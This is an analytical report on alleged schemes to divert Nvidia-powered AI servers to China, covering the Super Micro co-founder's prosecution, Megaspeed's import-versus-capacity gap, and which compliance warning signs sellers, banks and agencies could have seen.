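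Two independent directors then led an internal investigation with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the forensic accountants AlixPartners. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that the investigators had found no evidence that any "current member of senior management" knew of the alleged diversion. That wording excludes Liaw, who had left by then. The company also said it had not "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties or places. This is compatible with the charges, which allege that Company-1 bought the servers and hid their destination.

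The company said its compliance staff had acted in good faith. This is hard to reconcile with the allegations about a "friendly" auditor and a compliance worker who was away during the August audit, unless the company disputes those allegations or does not count those people as compliance staff. The company also dismissed or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It did not say what they had done, so their conduct may have been unrelated to Company-1.

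A federal grand jury in New York has subpoenaed Super Micro for documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, has asked for documents about customers, including the customer in this case. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the company will face charges.

### Sun's guilty plea and Liaw's trial

Sun and Liaw both pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. Sun changed his plea to guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. EconoTimes later dated his plea agreement to 12 November, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report based on a court filing, dates the plea itself to October.

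He pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The first three match the March 2026 charges, but the obstruction count was new. It may concern the December 2025 inspection, though the reports do not say so.

By pleading guilty, Sun admitted that he had knowingly joined an illegal scheme, so the prosecutors' allegations are no longer the only evidence that it existed. The news reports do not quote what he told the judge, and they cite the indictment for the details about the dummy servers and his false statements to the BIS officer. His plea also does not establish that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

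Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). That is after Liaw's scheduled trial, as is usual for a cooperating defendant, but Sun is not publicly known to have agreed to testify.

Sun's testimony could matter a great deal because many of Liaw's published texts could be innocent. Exports to much of Southeast Asia needed no licence in early 2025, so a salesman could lawfully hurry to deliver before the rules changed. He could also be delighted simply because a large customer had passed its audit. Prosecutors must prove that Liaw knew the servers were going to China, and Sun, who sent him the audit results, may be able to say whether Liaw also knew about the dummies. The encrypted messages about delivery locations in China may also help prosecutors,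 who say that some of the messages are about hiding the scheme from Super Micro's compliance team.

Liaw is free on a $5 million bond. He faces up to 20 years in prison on the export control count and five on each of the other two. Chang was still a fugitive in December 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Early reports gave 2 November 2026 as the trial date. At a hearing on 10 June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed the grand jury subpoena and argued that Super Micro's response could produce documents useful to the defence. The court then postponed the trial to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). No later change of date is publicly known. The case, number 1:26-cr-00100, is before Judge Edgardo Ramos.

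## Megaspeed's purchases compared with its data centres

Super Micro was still taking orders from Company-1 in August 2025. Six months earlier, it had put a compliance hold on another customer, Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia and Indonesia. On 8 December 2026, a court in New York unsealed a superseding (revised) indictment in the Super Micro case. It accuses Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, of diverting servers to China, partly on Megaspeed's behalf. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and no court has found, nor has anyone publicly admitted, that its chips went to China.

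Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed comes from comparing its GPU imports with its data centres. Customs records list about 136,000 imported GPUs, and running them would take a great deal of space and electricity.

### A Singapore company with a Chinese past

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split it off in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Megaspeed would have needed a licence to buy its advanced chips if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary.

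On paper, the new owner was a shell company belonging to James Tan, a Singaporean director based in Shanghai. The shell company's address was that of an accounting firm whose staff didn't know how to reach him. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told the newspaper that most of the directors were in China and most of the clients were Chinese. Nvidia's compliance team nevertheless concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owner was headquartered outside China.

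Both accounts could be accurate, because a share register doesn't show who provides the money or makes the decisions. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, uses Megaspeed as an example of opaque ownership. A seller could have asked what Tan paid 7Road for the business and who was financing the GPU purchases. The New York Times could not find out where the billions came from.

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, a Californian company that a corporate data service identifies as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. In 2023, the United States had put Inspur on its Entity List, which bars sales without a special licence. Legal experts told the newspaper that Nvidia could still sell freely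 to Aivres because it was an American company. None of the ten signals covers who owns the seller, but Nvidia had reason to look closely because Megaspeed had recently separated from one Chinese group and was buying mainly from the American arm of another.

One of the earliest shipments, dated 27 June 2024, contained $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, and the United States restricted it in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. A Malaysian buyer might have wanted H800s for a Chinese customer, or it might have bought surplus stock that could no longer go to China.

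The shipping record gave Speedmatrix's registered address, which was a dilapidated shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. Aivres and Malaysian customs had that address from the start. A registered address often differs from where a company operates, so asking which data centre would receive the servers was more useful.

### What others knew, and when

| Date | Event | Who had the record at the time |
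|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7Road splits off Megaspeed | Singapore's company register |
| June 2024 | Speedmatrix's large imports begin | Aivres, carriers, customs |
| September 2024 | A BIS official finds Nvidia products still in boxes in Malaysia | BIS, then Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities |
| Late February 2025 | Super Micro puts a compliance hold on Megaspeed | Super Micro |
| April to mid-May 2025 | Megaspeed makes most of its purchases | Sellers, Nvidia |
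| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list | Nvidia |
| October 2025 | The New York Times reports on Megaspeed, and a senator asks for an investigation | The public |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg compares its imports with what Nvidia saw | The public |
| February 2026 | A data-centre operator tells lenders it has replaced Megaspeed as a tenant | The operator and its lenders |
| 8 December 2026 | A court unseals the indictment that adds Shao | The public |

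The official from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park because the agency was suspicious of how much Megaspeed was buying. Boxed hardware adds to such suspicions because some companies show inspectors machines that they later send elsewhere. But even an honest company buying at Megaspeed's rate would probably have had many servers in boxes that September. Megaspeed had bought about $1 billion worth of Nvidia technology in roughly three months. At about $270,000 per eight-GPU server, that is about 3,700 servers, which would need about 37 megawatts.

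A return visit a few months later would have been more informative, particularly if the official had recorded serial numbers the first time. No later BIS visit is publicly known. After the September visit, American officials told Nvidia about their concerns, so Nvidia knew of the boxes about seven months before Megaspeed's largest purchases.

Those purchases came in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's investigation. 15 May was the deadline under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped before enforcing it. Liaw was hurrying Company-1's orders because of the same rule, although he gave the date as 13 May.

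Megaspeed's rush to buy alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because many honest buyers were also in a hurry. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) cites a report that Malaysia imported $5.33 billion of GPUs between February and April 2025, about an eighth of the revenue Nvidia expected for that quarter.

The published import figures also conflict. The New York Times counted roughly $1 billion of purchases in the nine months to June 2025. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, most of it within six weeks, which implies more than $2.3 billion in that period. Bloomberg included Indonesian as well as Malaysian records, which may explain part of the difference. Some purchases may also have arrived later or under another importer's name.

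### How many megawatts the chips would need

Bloomberg's total of $4.6 billion for 136,000 GPUs averages about $33,800 per GPU, or $271,000 for an eight-GPU server. This is close to the prices in the Atlanta and Earthmade orders, so the count and the value are at least consistent with each other.

At eight GPUs per server, Megaspeed imported the equivalent of 17,000 servers. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need 170 megawatts, before cooling.

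The best public figure for the power available to Megaspeed is 68.4 megawatts. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had earmarked this amount for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). That much power would run 6,840 servers holding about 55,000 GPUs, or 40% of the imports. The other 81,000 GPUs would need about 102 megawatts elsewhere.

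The size of this gap depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Power needed | Compared with 68.4 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 136,000 GPUs, 10 kW per server | 170 MW | 102 MW short |
| The same, but half the servers use 14 kW | 204 MW | 136 MW short |
| The first estimate, plus 30% for cooling | 221 MW | 153 MW short |
| $4.6 billion of hardware, at $50 billion per gigawatt | 92 MW | 24 MW short |
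| $2 billion of hardware, at $271,000 and 10 kW per server | 74 MW | 6 MW short |
| $2 billion of hardware, at $50 billion per gigawatt | 40 MW | 28 MW to spare |

The higher figure, 14 kilowatts, is roughly the most that an eight-GPU server draws with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Cooling should count only if the 68.4 megawatts covers the whole building, and operators often quote only the power available to the computers.

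The price per gigawatt comes from The Information, which puts the cost of setting up one gigawatt of Nvidia-powered servers at more than $50 billion. That cost may include equipment that Bloomberg's customs figures leave out, so dividing the import value by it probably gives too low a power estimate for Megaspeed. Even so, two reasonable methods can give estimates that differ by almost a factor of two. With the smaller import count, the gap could disappear.

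The available power is even less certain than the power needed. Megaspeed used several sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its total capacity is not public. If it had another 102 megawatts elsewhere, the main estimate would show no gap. On the other hand, some of the 68.4 megawatts may have been capacity reserved for later, with no working servers. Bloomberg found that the data centres Nvidia described to Washington didn't match those in Megaspeed's own public account.

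Counting the chips gives stronger evidence because it does not depend on electricity. More than half of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwell hardware, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs when they visited Megaspeed's data centres. If "more than half" refers to the number of GPUs, Megaspeed imported at least 68,000 Blackwells. If Nvidia's staff saw 5,000 of them, at least 63,000 were somewhere else.

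If "more than half" instead refers to value, the total would be about 37,000 Blackwells, assuming $500,000 per eight-GPU server, and about 32,000 of them would be outside the data centres. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, a digest of Bloomberg's report, also gives a difference of tens of thousands between the chips imported and those Nvidia saw.

An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that Nvidia had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official did not say whether the amount in storage matched the amount missing from the data centres. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier. At the rate assumed for Company-1's stored servers, $2.3 billion worth of hardware would lose about $38 million in value each month. If the hardware was in storage because construction was late, Megaspeed's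 bank and landlord should have known about the delay.

Another clue was in a 2024 investor presentation in Mandarin, in which Megaspeed described a large Nvidia computing cluster "built in a specific area" without saying where. A Chinese company with the same branding later advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia GPUs near a site in Shanghai. The advertisements were public, but they don't show that Megaspeed supplied the GPUs, because some Chinese companies bought theirs before the controls took effect or from other sources.

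### Nvidia's checks and its decision to stop supplying Megaspeed

Nvidia publicly defended Megaspeed in late 2025. In October, a spokesman said Nvidia employees had visited that week and found no evidence of diversion. He called the company "a small commercial cloud" of a kind American rules allowed. In mid-November, Nvidia said its visits confirmed that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". In December, it said more cautiously that it had identified "substantially" all of them.

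By then, Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed, having put it on its no-sell list in June 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that it did so because Megaspeed would not open some boxes, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). It is unclear how many boxes these were, where Megaspeed kept them, or whether Nvidia's staff later saw inside.

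The October statement is compatible with the no-sell decision, because Nvidia could have found no evidence of diversion and still been unable to rule it out. The November statement is harder to reconcile with that decision, unless Megaspeed had opened the boxes in the meantime. Counting closed boxes would not have been enough to rule out diversion, because they could have held dummy servers like those prosecutors describe in the Company-1 case.

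Megaspeed also imported more hardware than the description of a "small" cloud would suggest. By the end of 2025, it was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. The Office of Senator Cotton (2025) calculated that Megaspeed's purchases came to nearly 2% of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales worldwide. If Megaspeed's working data centres were small, Nvidia should have asked what the company was doing with so much hardware.

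Nvidia did not mention the list in its reply to The New York Times. It confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why. The newspaper noted that the pause coincided with enforcement in Singapore and Malaysia, but Nvidia's own refusal to sell would explain it at least as well. Nvidia also said it had "engaged with the U.S. government" about Megaspeed, so officials may have known about the list before the public did.

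Another batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025, about five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Megaspeed may have ordered them earlier or bought them from a reseller's stock. Jensen Huang told the senators that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened through the "customer's customer's customer". But Megaspeed was large enough for Nvidia to visit repeatedly. Nvidia could also have told every server maker not to supply Megaspeed, although whether it did is not publicly known.

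Bridge, the data-centre operator, told its lenders in February 2026 that Zenlayer, an American company, had taken over all 68.4 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge ended Megaspeed's contract after the US investigation began. If Megaspeed had been running servers there, it had to move up to 55,000 GPUs elsewhere. Nvidia would not tell Bloomberg whether it knew about the change or had visited in recent months.

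Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In October 2025 it said it complied with all applicable laws, including American export controls. It later called itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and said it was conducting an internal inquiry. Malaysia's trade ministry said in late 2025 that it had found no clear evidence of violations so far and would welcome credible information. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia still had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter.

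Megaspeed rented capacity at many sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. American rules generally allowed such rentals at the time, so having Chinese customers does not prove diversion either.

### The charges against Shuwei Shao

One of the companies Shao owns makes parts for China's missiles and radar, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors allege that he financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged the servers' shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. The alleged customers include a Chinese conglomerate with military ties.

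Super Micro had placed Megaspeed on hold by the end of February 2025. The broker Willy Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it would fail Super Micro's compliance checks. Prosecutors say Liaw then asked Sun to use a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Around 1 April, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business".

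Tommy English allegedly also returned to a server maker with a new end user after his first order failed. In the Megaspeed case, however, one of the seller's own directors allegedly suggested the new name. Super Micro's honest staff could not have matched the Japanese company's name to the hold on Megaspeed, but they could have asked where the company would run 1,000 servers, which need about 10 megawatts. The Japanese company's bank might have seen whether Shao provided the money. The published accounts don't explain how the payments moved or how many of these servers the Japanese company received.

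Liaw's message about the real buyer, if authentic, is strong evidence that he was evading Super Micro's compliance team. It is weaker evidence that he knew the servers were going to China, because Megaspeed had data centres in Southeast Asia. Sun pleaded guilty in October, before the new indictment, and nothing published shows that he admitted the allegations about Megaspeed.

In July 2025, a month after Nvidia's no-sell decision, Liaw allegedly urged Shao in a private message to order another 256 servers. That autumn, he also privately sent Shao a screenshot of The New York Times' article about Megaspeed, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

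The indictment and the capacity comparison seem to cover largely different machines, so a conviction of Liaw or Shao may not reveal what happened to the GPUs in the comparison. Most of the Malaysian imports that The New York Times traced came from Aivres, while the indictment concerns Super Micro's servers. Customs data also would not normally list an order by the Japanese company as a Megaspeed import.

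*US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) describes the whole $2.5 billion as servers for Megaspeed and other customers. That figure first appeared in the March charges about Company-1, and Megaspeed's share is not public. Company-1 is probably not Megaspeed, because Super Micro kept accepting Company-1's orders after putting Megaspeed on hold.

### Which signals were visible

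The table covers the purchases by Megaspeed and Speedmatrix and leaves out the alleged orders through Shao and the Japanese company.

| Signal | Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | Outsider with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New since October 2022 | Yes: split off in 2023, large imports from June 2024 | Company registers, Nvidia |
| 2. Business does not fit the order | No for the parent, a cloud company; possible from June 2024 for Speedmatrix's address | Aivres, customs |
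| 3. End user cannot be verified or has undisclosed Chinese ties | Possible: Chinese origins were on record from 2023, but continuing Chinese control is unproven | Company registers, Nvidia |
| 4. Delivery to a forwarder or trader | Not reported | Carriers, customs |
| 5. Misleading description | No, for the published June 2024 shipment: the record named the H800s | Customs |
| 6. Surge or rush | Yes: summer 2024 and April to May 2025 | Sellers, Nvidia, customs |
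| 7. Payer is neither buyer nor consignee | Not known | Aivres, banks |
| 8. Money from Hong Kong or mainland China | Not known | Megaspeed's bank |
| 9. Sums beyond known means | Likely: by September 2024, about $1 billion from a company split off the year before | Megaspeed's bank, sellers |
| 10. Goods not installed or closed to inspection | Yes: September 2024, and a refusal to open boxes by June 2025 | BIS, Nvidia |

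Signal 10 appeared while Megaspeed was still buying. According to The New York Times, about half of the $2 billion in purchases came after the BIS visit, and Bloomberg's figures suggest a much larger share. Super Micro's hold could not have stopped Megaspeed from buying from Aivres. Nvidia supplied both server makers, so it was better placed to pause sales until Megaspeed had installed or unpacked what it already had.

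### The inquiries in Washington and Singapore

The Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed when Senator Tom Cotton asked it to do so on 13 October 2025. In his letter, Cotton called the matter "yet another case of diversion", although sources in the newspaper article he relied on said officials suspected diversion but had no conclusive evidence.

Investigators were looking at two possible offences. Megaspeed might have sent chips to China without a licence, or it might have been a Chinese company in practice and needed a licence to buy them at all. The second would be an offence even if every GPU was still in Malaysia, so a complete inventory would not rule it out.

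Singapore police detained Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed, for questioning and restricted her travel. She is not related to Jensen Huang. By December 2025 she was out of custody and assisting the police. The American indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing. No charge against Megaspeed is publicly known in either country.

Shao, a fugitive believed to be in China, faces the same three conspiracy counts as Liaw and Chang. Oreskovic notes that the indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to alleged smuggling. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part.

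## Which warning signs recur, and who could see them

The eight prosecutions contain eleven sets of transactions that can be compared on the ten signals, since the Houston, Singapore and New York prosecutions each involve two. The table assumes that the charges are right and uses these codes:

- **F:** an outsider had the signal on record before the first charged shipment.
- **L:** an outsider had it before the last charged shipment, but perhaps not before the first.
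- **S:** as far as is known, outsiders learned of it only through a search or another late check.
- **m:** the signal is likely or possible.
- **no:** it was absent or could not arise.
- **?:** the answer is not public.

| Case | 1 New | 2 Misfit | 3 End user | 4 Forwarder | 5 Label | 6 Surge | 7 Payer | 8 China money | 9 Means | 10 Missing | Clear (F, L, S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
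| ALX | F | m | S | L | S | m | L | L | m | S | 7 |
| Earthmade | ? | no | S | m | no | m | m | ? | m | L | 2 |
| Janford | m | F | S | m | ? | ? | m | L | m | ? | 3 |
| Hao Global | F | F | S | ? | L | L | m | L | F | ? | 7 |
| Relabelled exports, Houston | ? | S | S | L | L | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 4 |
| English's Thai orders | ? | m | F | ? | no | ? | m | ? | m | no | 1 |
| Aperia | ? | no | S | ? | ? | m | ? | ? | ? | m | 1 |
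| Luxuriate Your Life | m | m | S | ? | ? | m | m | ? | m | ? | 1 |
| Flying Tiger | ? | F | S | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 2 |
| Company-1 | ? | m | S | ? | L | L | ? | ? | m | L | 4 |
| Megaspeed | F | m | m | ? | no | L | ? | ? | m | L | 3 |
| **Clear cases** | 3 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 35 |

English's servers never shipped, so the F in his row means the sellers noticed in time. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and its row covers its known imports.

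Only the Hao Global row is based largely on a guilty plea. Willy Sun's plea supports the existence of the Company-1 scheme, but most details in that row come from the indictment. More may come out at Wally Liaw's trial. EconoTimes reports that Sun's plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. The other rows are based on charges or, for Megaspeed, on press reports and official statements.

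### Which signals are common

A false or unverifiable end user appears in ten of the eleven rows, mostly because prosecutors usually have to show that somebody lied about the destination or the user. The Thai case is the only one in which an outsider is known to have established the problem before the goods could leave.

A business that doesn't fit the order is a more informative signal, because the public record has at least partial evidence about it for every row. The mismatch is clear in four rows, arguable in five and absent in two. The two companies without it, Earthmade and Aperia, were both in businesses that buy servers.

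Misleading labels or packaging are clear in four rows and absent in three, including the Thai case, where there was nothing to label. Missing or uninstalled goods are also clear in four rows. The evidence in ALX's row looks slightly stronger than it is, because one failed check in Singapore is counted as both an unverifiable customer and missing goods.

Payment signals may be more common than they look, because bank records are seldom public. A third-party payer is clear only for ALX, but likely or possible in five other rows. Sums beyond the buyer's means are clear only for Hao Global, but likely or possible in seven other rows. Prosecutors have said where the buyer's money came from in four cases. It clearly came from mainland China or Hong Kong in three of them, and from Malaysia in the fourth, Earthmade. That share is probably too high for diverted shipments in general, since prosecutors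 have good reason to publicise a payment from China and little reason to mention an ordinary one.

The same is true of freight forwarders. In announcing the ALX charges, the U.S. Department of Justice said that forwarders like those ALX shipped to are commonly used to conceal shipments to China. The department did not say how many honest exporters also use them, and it had no reason to.

Of the 110 cells in the table, 42 are marked unknown and only six are marked absent. O'Neill writes that his affidavit "does not set forth all my knowledge", and other charging papers are probably just as selective. The counts are therefore minimums, and they can't show how often a signal occurs in diverted shipments.

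Eight of the 35 clear signals were visible before the first charged shipment, and another 15 became visible before the last one. The other 12 apparently came to light too late to stop any of the charged shipments. All eight early signals concerned who the customer was or what it could afford. Shipping papers and payments from China may also have been visible that early in some cases, but the published dates don't establish this. On this evidence, checking the customer offers the best chance of stopping a first shipment, while shipping and bank records are more likely to help stop later ones.

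### What each outsider could see alone

The next table shows how many clear signals each kind of outsider could have recognised from its own records alone before the last shipment. Counts of likely or possible signals are in parentheses. Where a case involved several companies or agencies of the same kind, the figure is for the one that could have seen the most signals.

| Case | Seller | Chip maker | Bank | Customs or other agency | Forwarder | Public register |
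|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX | 1 (3) | ? | 1 (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earthmade | 0 (1) | ? | 0 (2) | 1 | 0 (1) | ? |
| Janford | 1 (1) | ? | 2 (1) | 0 (2) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Hao Global | 4 | ? | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relabelled exports | ? | ? | ? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| English's Thai orders | 1 (3) | 1 | 0 (1) | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Aperia | 0 (2) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 0 (4) | ? | 0 (1) | ? | ? | 0 (1) |
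| Flying Tiger | 1 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Company-1 | 2 (2) | ? | 0 (1) | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Megaspeed | 2 (2) | 3 (1) | 0 (1) | 2 | ? | 1 (1) |

Sellers could see twelve clear signals, more than anyone else, and four of those were in Lenovo's records on Hao Global. Sellers could have seen all eight signals that were visible before a first shipment. In most rows, a seller that independently contacted the named end user might have found another signal.

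The ALX case had seven clear warning signs, but no outsider could see more than one of them from their own records.

Banks had six clear signals, all in the ALX, Janford and Hao Global cases. In all three, a bank could see money arriving from China or Hong Kong. For Janford and Hao Global, it could also see that the company had no obvious reason to buy computers. Banks might have seen as much in the other cases, but the banks' records are not public.

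Nvidia had three clear signals about Megaspeed, more than either of the server makers known to have dealt with it. Little is known about what Nvidia saw in the other cases, except the Thai one. Nvidia supplied the GPUs in nearly all these machines, so it may have been able to see more than the table shows.

Company registers were the least useful source. They showed that ALX and Megaspeed were new, but made the older Hao Global and Luxuriate Your Life look safer than they were.

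A single signal can still be decisive. The table lists only one for the American logistics company in the Houston case, but what the company's representative told agents led to the seizure.

The CyberScoop opinion piece *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* argues that enforcement should move from "the airport gate to the factory floor". The early warning signs support checking buyers before the goods leave the seller. But in the New York and Keelung cases, prosecutors have charged people who worked for the seller or the chip maker, so a company's own checks need some outside oversight.

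### Three kinds of buyer

ALX, Janford, Hao Global and the exporter behind the relabelled goods were small companies with weak cover stories, and they showed an average of about five clear warning signs each. The sums ranged from Janford's $3.89 million in wire transfers, which Tom's Hardware calls "hardly a considerable sum" for this market, to the $160 million of GPUs that Hao Global agreed to buy. A seller or bank could often have found something odd without knowing much about AI hardware.

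Earthmade, English's company, Aperia and perhaps Luxuriate Your Life had a more plausible reason to buy servers but allegedly lied about who would use them. Their orders or alleged totals ranged from about $140 million to more than $300 million, and they averaged just over one clear warning sign each. Erich Grunewald, a chip-smuggling researcher, told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists who may have a legitimate trading company and then discover how profitable GPUs are. Such a company can have a long history, real customers and a working website, so the most useful check is on the supposed end user.

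Company-1, which bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Flying Tiger, which bought only 130 machines, both allegedly had help from people inside the seller or chip maker. Inside help is therefore not limited to the largest buyers, and it makes every signal that depends on paperwork less reliable.

Megaspeed falls between the last two groups. It was a real cloud company, and its known imports came mainly from Aivres, where nobody has alleged inside help. But prosecutors say Liaw helped it get around Super Micro's hold by using another company's name.

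The small companies showed about five clear warning signs, the established traders about one, and the two buyers that spent billions three or four. Unlike the small companies, those two buyers stood out because their orders grew very quickly and inspectors found large amounts of uninstalled hardware.

Differences in the available documents may explain part of this pattern. The public can read detailed affidavits about Houston, but knows about Earthmade mainly from an official announcement and press accounts of an indictment. Neither document length nor order size fully explains the pattern, though. The complaint against English, Kelly and Zheng has 41 pages, according to The Daily Signal, yet their orders show only one clear signal. Hao Global and Luxuriate Your Life sought similar amounts of hardware, but Hao Global has seven clear signals and Luxuriate Your Life has one.

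### How the authorities found out, and how long it took

The delays below run from the first clear signal that an outsider could see to the first known arrest, charge or plea.

| Case | First clear signal | How the authorities learned of it | First arrest, charge or plea | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX | Late 2022 | Not public | August 2025 | About 33 months |
| Earthmade | March 2024 | Not public | October 2026 | 31 months |
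| Janford | By October 2024 | Not public | November 2025 | At least 13 months |
| Hao Global | October 2024 | Not public; agents stopped a shipment in February 2025 | October 2025 (plea) | 12 months |
| Relabelled exports | March 2025 | Logistics company employee, May 2025 | November 2025 | 8 months |
| English's Thai orders | January 2024 | Anonymous participant and, reportedly, the sellers | March 2026 | 26 months |
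| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life | None known to be visible in time | Anonymous tip | February 2025 | Not measurable |
| Flying Tiger | Order date not public | Not public; Super Micro says it cooperated | August 2026 (charges) | Not known |
| Company-1 | Late 2024 | Not public | March 2026 | About 15 months |
| Megaspeed | June 2024 | BIS was suspicious of its purchases by September 2024 | December 2026 (charge against Shao) | 30 months |

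Prosecutions whose origins are known usually began when someone came forward. The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip. Mike Huneke, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *China-Linked AI Chip Smuggling Network* (2025), credits "an employee at a U.S. logistics company speaking up" with making the undercover operation in the Houston case possible. The earlier interception in Atlanta may have had a different source.

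Sellers may also have done more to expose the Thai case than other accounts suggest. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off federal law enforcement. This supports CRN's identification of the server maker, but it is unclear whether the companies contacted the authorities before or after the anonymous participant did. If they reported the order promptly, late reporting did not cause the two-year gap before the arrests.

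No case is publicly known to have started with a bank's report, though confidential reports may have helped in several. Press coverage does not appear to have started any prosecutions either. The New York Times published its investigation of Megaspeed a year after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited the company's data centre.

Grunewald told The Wire China that a bipartisan bill in Congress would give people a stronger incentive to report export violations, and that ideally they would receive a share of the penalty. A reward could be particularly useful for warehouse and logistics workers, who may see the goods but have no compliance role. It would also give people a reason to make false reports, so BIS would need enough staff to check them. The same article describes a steady loss of staff at BIS since early 2025.

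The delays range from 8 to 33 months, but not all of that time was wasted. Investigators need time to prove intent, and ALX's delay is counted from its founding, which was not grounds for an arrest. If it is counted instead from ALX's first dated payment from China, in January 2024, the delay falls to 19 months.

Smugglers can ship servers abroad much faster than prosecutors can complete a case. Hao Global's first GPUs left the United States within about two months of its first order, nearly a year before Hsu pleaded guilty. To prevent diversion, someone therefore has to hold the order or detain the shipment long before there is enough evidence for an arrest.

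### How the published lists compare

The eleven red flags from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) match the table well on new customers, sudden growth, unsuitable consignees and end users that a seller cannot verify. The match is weaker support than it seems, because BIS says it wrote the list in response to diversion schemes it had already identified, and some of those may be the same schemes that prosecutors later charged.

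None of the eleven flags on the BIS list concerns payment. A seller who followed only this list could miss all five clear payment signals in the table and another twelve that are likely or possible. The older FinCEN notice covers payments, but it is addressed mainly to banks. The BIS list also has no flag for mislabelled goods, which are a clear signal in four rows of the table.

Some BIS flags hardly appear in the cases. One is a purchaser in a country to which exports need a licence. The charged buyers generally named countries that did not require one. The clearest exception is an invoice in the Houston case that named a buyer in Hong Kong and described the goods as adapters. No published account mentions a residential customer address or an address shared with a company on a US restricted list. These flags may still work as deterrents, since a smuggler who has read the list can avoid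 them.

Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* highlights BIS's indicators for data centres and companies that rent out computing power. These indicators fit Company-1, Megaspeed and Aperia much better than the small shells. A seller could have questioned the shells before asking about electricity. Huneke emphasises frontline staff and public information, both of which helped expose the false labels in the Houston case.

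A seller looking only for shell companies could have missed the larger cases. Earthmade openly sold servers, and Company-1 was an established customer that had passed an audit. Other analyses give shells a larger role than the table does. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four cases as a single method in which a shell buys the chips, forged papers hide the real buyer, and a broker in Southeast Asia reroutes the chips. That description fits Janford better than Earthmade or Company-1.

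FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, also stresses shell companies. It places the dummy servers in American warehouses, but prosecutors say they were at Company-1's premises in Southeast Asia. The location affects who could have caught the deception, because an audit in Southeast Asia depends heavily on the seller's local staff and occasional visits by American officials.

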